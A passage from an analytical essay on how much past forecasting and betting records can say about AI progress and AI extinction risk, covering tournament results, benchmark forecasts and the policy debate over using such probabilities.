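These figures assume that each outcome is independent, but a single model release can settle many AI contracts at once. If contracts come in groups of ten and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the researcher needs about 9,600 contracts instead of 2,600, or 3.7 times as many. If all the contracts in a group always resolve the same way, the researcher needs 26,000.

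Existing records contain much less information when many of the forecasts concern the same or related events. When Le accounted for trades on the same event, the margins of error were about 50 times as large as when every trade was assumed to be independent. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the 58.7 million Kalshi trades in Le's analysis give about as much information as 23,000 independent trades. Polymarket had 3,656 resolved technology contracts by March 2026, but they came from at most about 1,000 events, many of which had nothing to do with AI.

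### The record on AI questions

Forecasts of AI progress provide evidence closer to the subject, although they can't calibrate probabilities near zero. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* Four of them asked about AI performance. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

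| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the olympiad in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so.

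These results favor the experts more strongly if the four outcomes are independent than if they are linked. If they are independent, each group's four probabilities can be multiplied together, which makes the combined result 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models probably contributed to all four outcomes. If the four together provide only as much information as one typical outcome, the ratio is about 2.8.

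The experts had no such advantage across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that if policymakers trust either experts' or superforecasters' estimates of AI risk, they should trust the superforecasters', because experts in a subject tend to forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. The later results don't support that preference, at least for short-run questions.

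The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Correcting their AI forecasts for a general pessimism about technology would therefore be a mistake.

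Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't beat the trend formula either. The Forecasting Research Institute says the formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Their good record is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

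Later forecasts of AI benchmarks were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with results at the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
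| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that a model could give non-experts much help. A single event with a 30% forecast is weak evidence of bias, but this one concerned a dangerous ability and not just a test score.

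Three-quarters of these forecasters thought that AI able to outperform humans at every task had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their success at forecasting benchmarks doesn't confirm that view. Those who expected such AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. Most of the group had also joined the survey through a newsletter and posts by AI Digest, its organizer, so they weren't typical of AI experts.

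In spring 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters again expected slower progress than occurred. Participants estimated how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, an AI system would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

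AI researchers have revised their forecasts in the same direction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that in a large survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year. The new date could be too early, so the change doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was wrong, but it shows how quickly expert opinion can change.

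### From capabilities to catastrophe

AI would have to be very capable to kill a large share of humanity, so a forecaster who thinks such AI is a century away will give a low risk by 2100. The argument for raising catastrophe forecasts is that if this forecaster has repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress, the low figure may rest on the same mistake.

We can roughly estimate how much underestimating the pace of AI progress lowers the forecast. In 2025, the average expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. The panel's later median forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If those are the only two possibilities, the overall risk is 3.8%. It would be 6% if rapid progress had a 50% chance, and 10% if rapid progress were certain. On these figures, underestimating the pace of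 AI progress can make the forecast too low by a factor of at most 2.6.

But the 10% could be too high or too low, and benchmark scores don't test it. The right figure depends on whether developers can control very capable systems, whether governments respond in time, and whether an AI system would attempt something catastrophic at all. More capable AI could also help with defense. A forecaster can underestimate progress in mathematics and still overestimate the chance that a capable system escapes control.

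Expecting AI to have a large impact is different from expecting it to cause a catastrophe. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters who answered both times raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Yet in the spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Someone can expect a positive effect on balance and still see a small chance of catastrophe, so these answers don't show that either group thinks the risk is negligible.

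In the most direct test, the Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The test could easily have missed a modest relationship, because it used so few questions and only a handful were about AI. But it gives no reason to side with either the worried or the skeptical participants.

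Even a generous reading of the AI results would have a limited effect on the pooled estimate. Giving equal weight to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% produces an average of 1.7%. If the ratio of 2.8 also applied to their views on extinction, the experts would get 74% of the weight and the average would rise to 2.3%. A ratio of 65 would raise it to 3.0%. Because the record can only shift weight between existing forecasts, it can't show that the right figure lies outside their range.

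### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of AI extinction. They accept that a forecaster could persuade a skeptic with a record of similar events, a well-supported theory, or personal skill at forecasting. AI extinction has no such record or theory. Skill doesn't replace them, because nobody can check a forecaster's record on comparable events, and a good record on other events, such as elections, isn't enough to make the forecast credible.

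Disagreement among the forecasters supports this concern. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that participants' written explanations contained speculation about how AI might behave rather than quantitative models.

They also object on grounds of political legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons they could accept, and an unexplained guess isn't one. They compare the use of extinction probabilities to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence justifies belief because the stakes are infinite. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a very small made-up probability could justify any policy.

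A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is a confident judgment about something they consider impossible to estimate. They favor policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

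A government that does nothing is also acting on a view about the probability, whether or not it states a number. Suppose a policy costs $1,000 per person and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. If a life is worth $10 million, as in Jones's calculation, the policy is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.1%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower. The superforecasters' median and the experts' are both above 0.1%, so their disagreement wouldn't affect this decision. At $10,000 per person, the threshold would be 1%, which is between the two medians, and the decision would depend on which forecast the government used.

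Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that both medians may be far too high, and nothing in the betting or forecasting record rules that out. They also place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others. That is a reasonable way to decide who must justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. It is also less useful for judging measures that restrict nobody, such as paying for safety research.

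Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from an overall probability, however accurate. For asteroids, we can estimate the risk if nobody acts and then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers. Two forecasters who agree about everything else might give 0.5% and 5% because the first assumes governments will act and the second assumes they won't. Using the lower figure as a reason not to act would then be a mistake.

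Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND, take a middle position, although they discuss forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, not the probability of extinction. They agree that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check its calibration. But they recommend that governments prepare for AI as defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments would prepare for several plausible scenarios and decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. Forecasters would estimate how different policies would change the outcome.

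Narayanan and Kapoor accept these nearer-term forecasts because people can check them. They warn that many benchmarks are weak evidence of AI's effects on the world, and would prefer forecasts of changes in employment or military spending on AI, for example.

Scenario planning reduces the need for a precise probability but still requires a rough one. A government can't prepare equally for every imaginable scenario, and calling one plausible is already a judgment about its probability. How much a government should spend on preparing for AI catastrophe depends partly on whether the chance is nearer 1% or one in a million. Past records can't settle that question, so the estimate has to come from arguments about AI itself.
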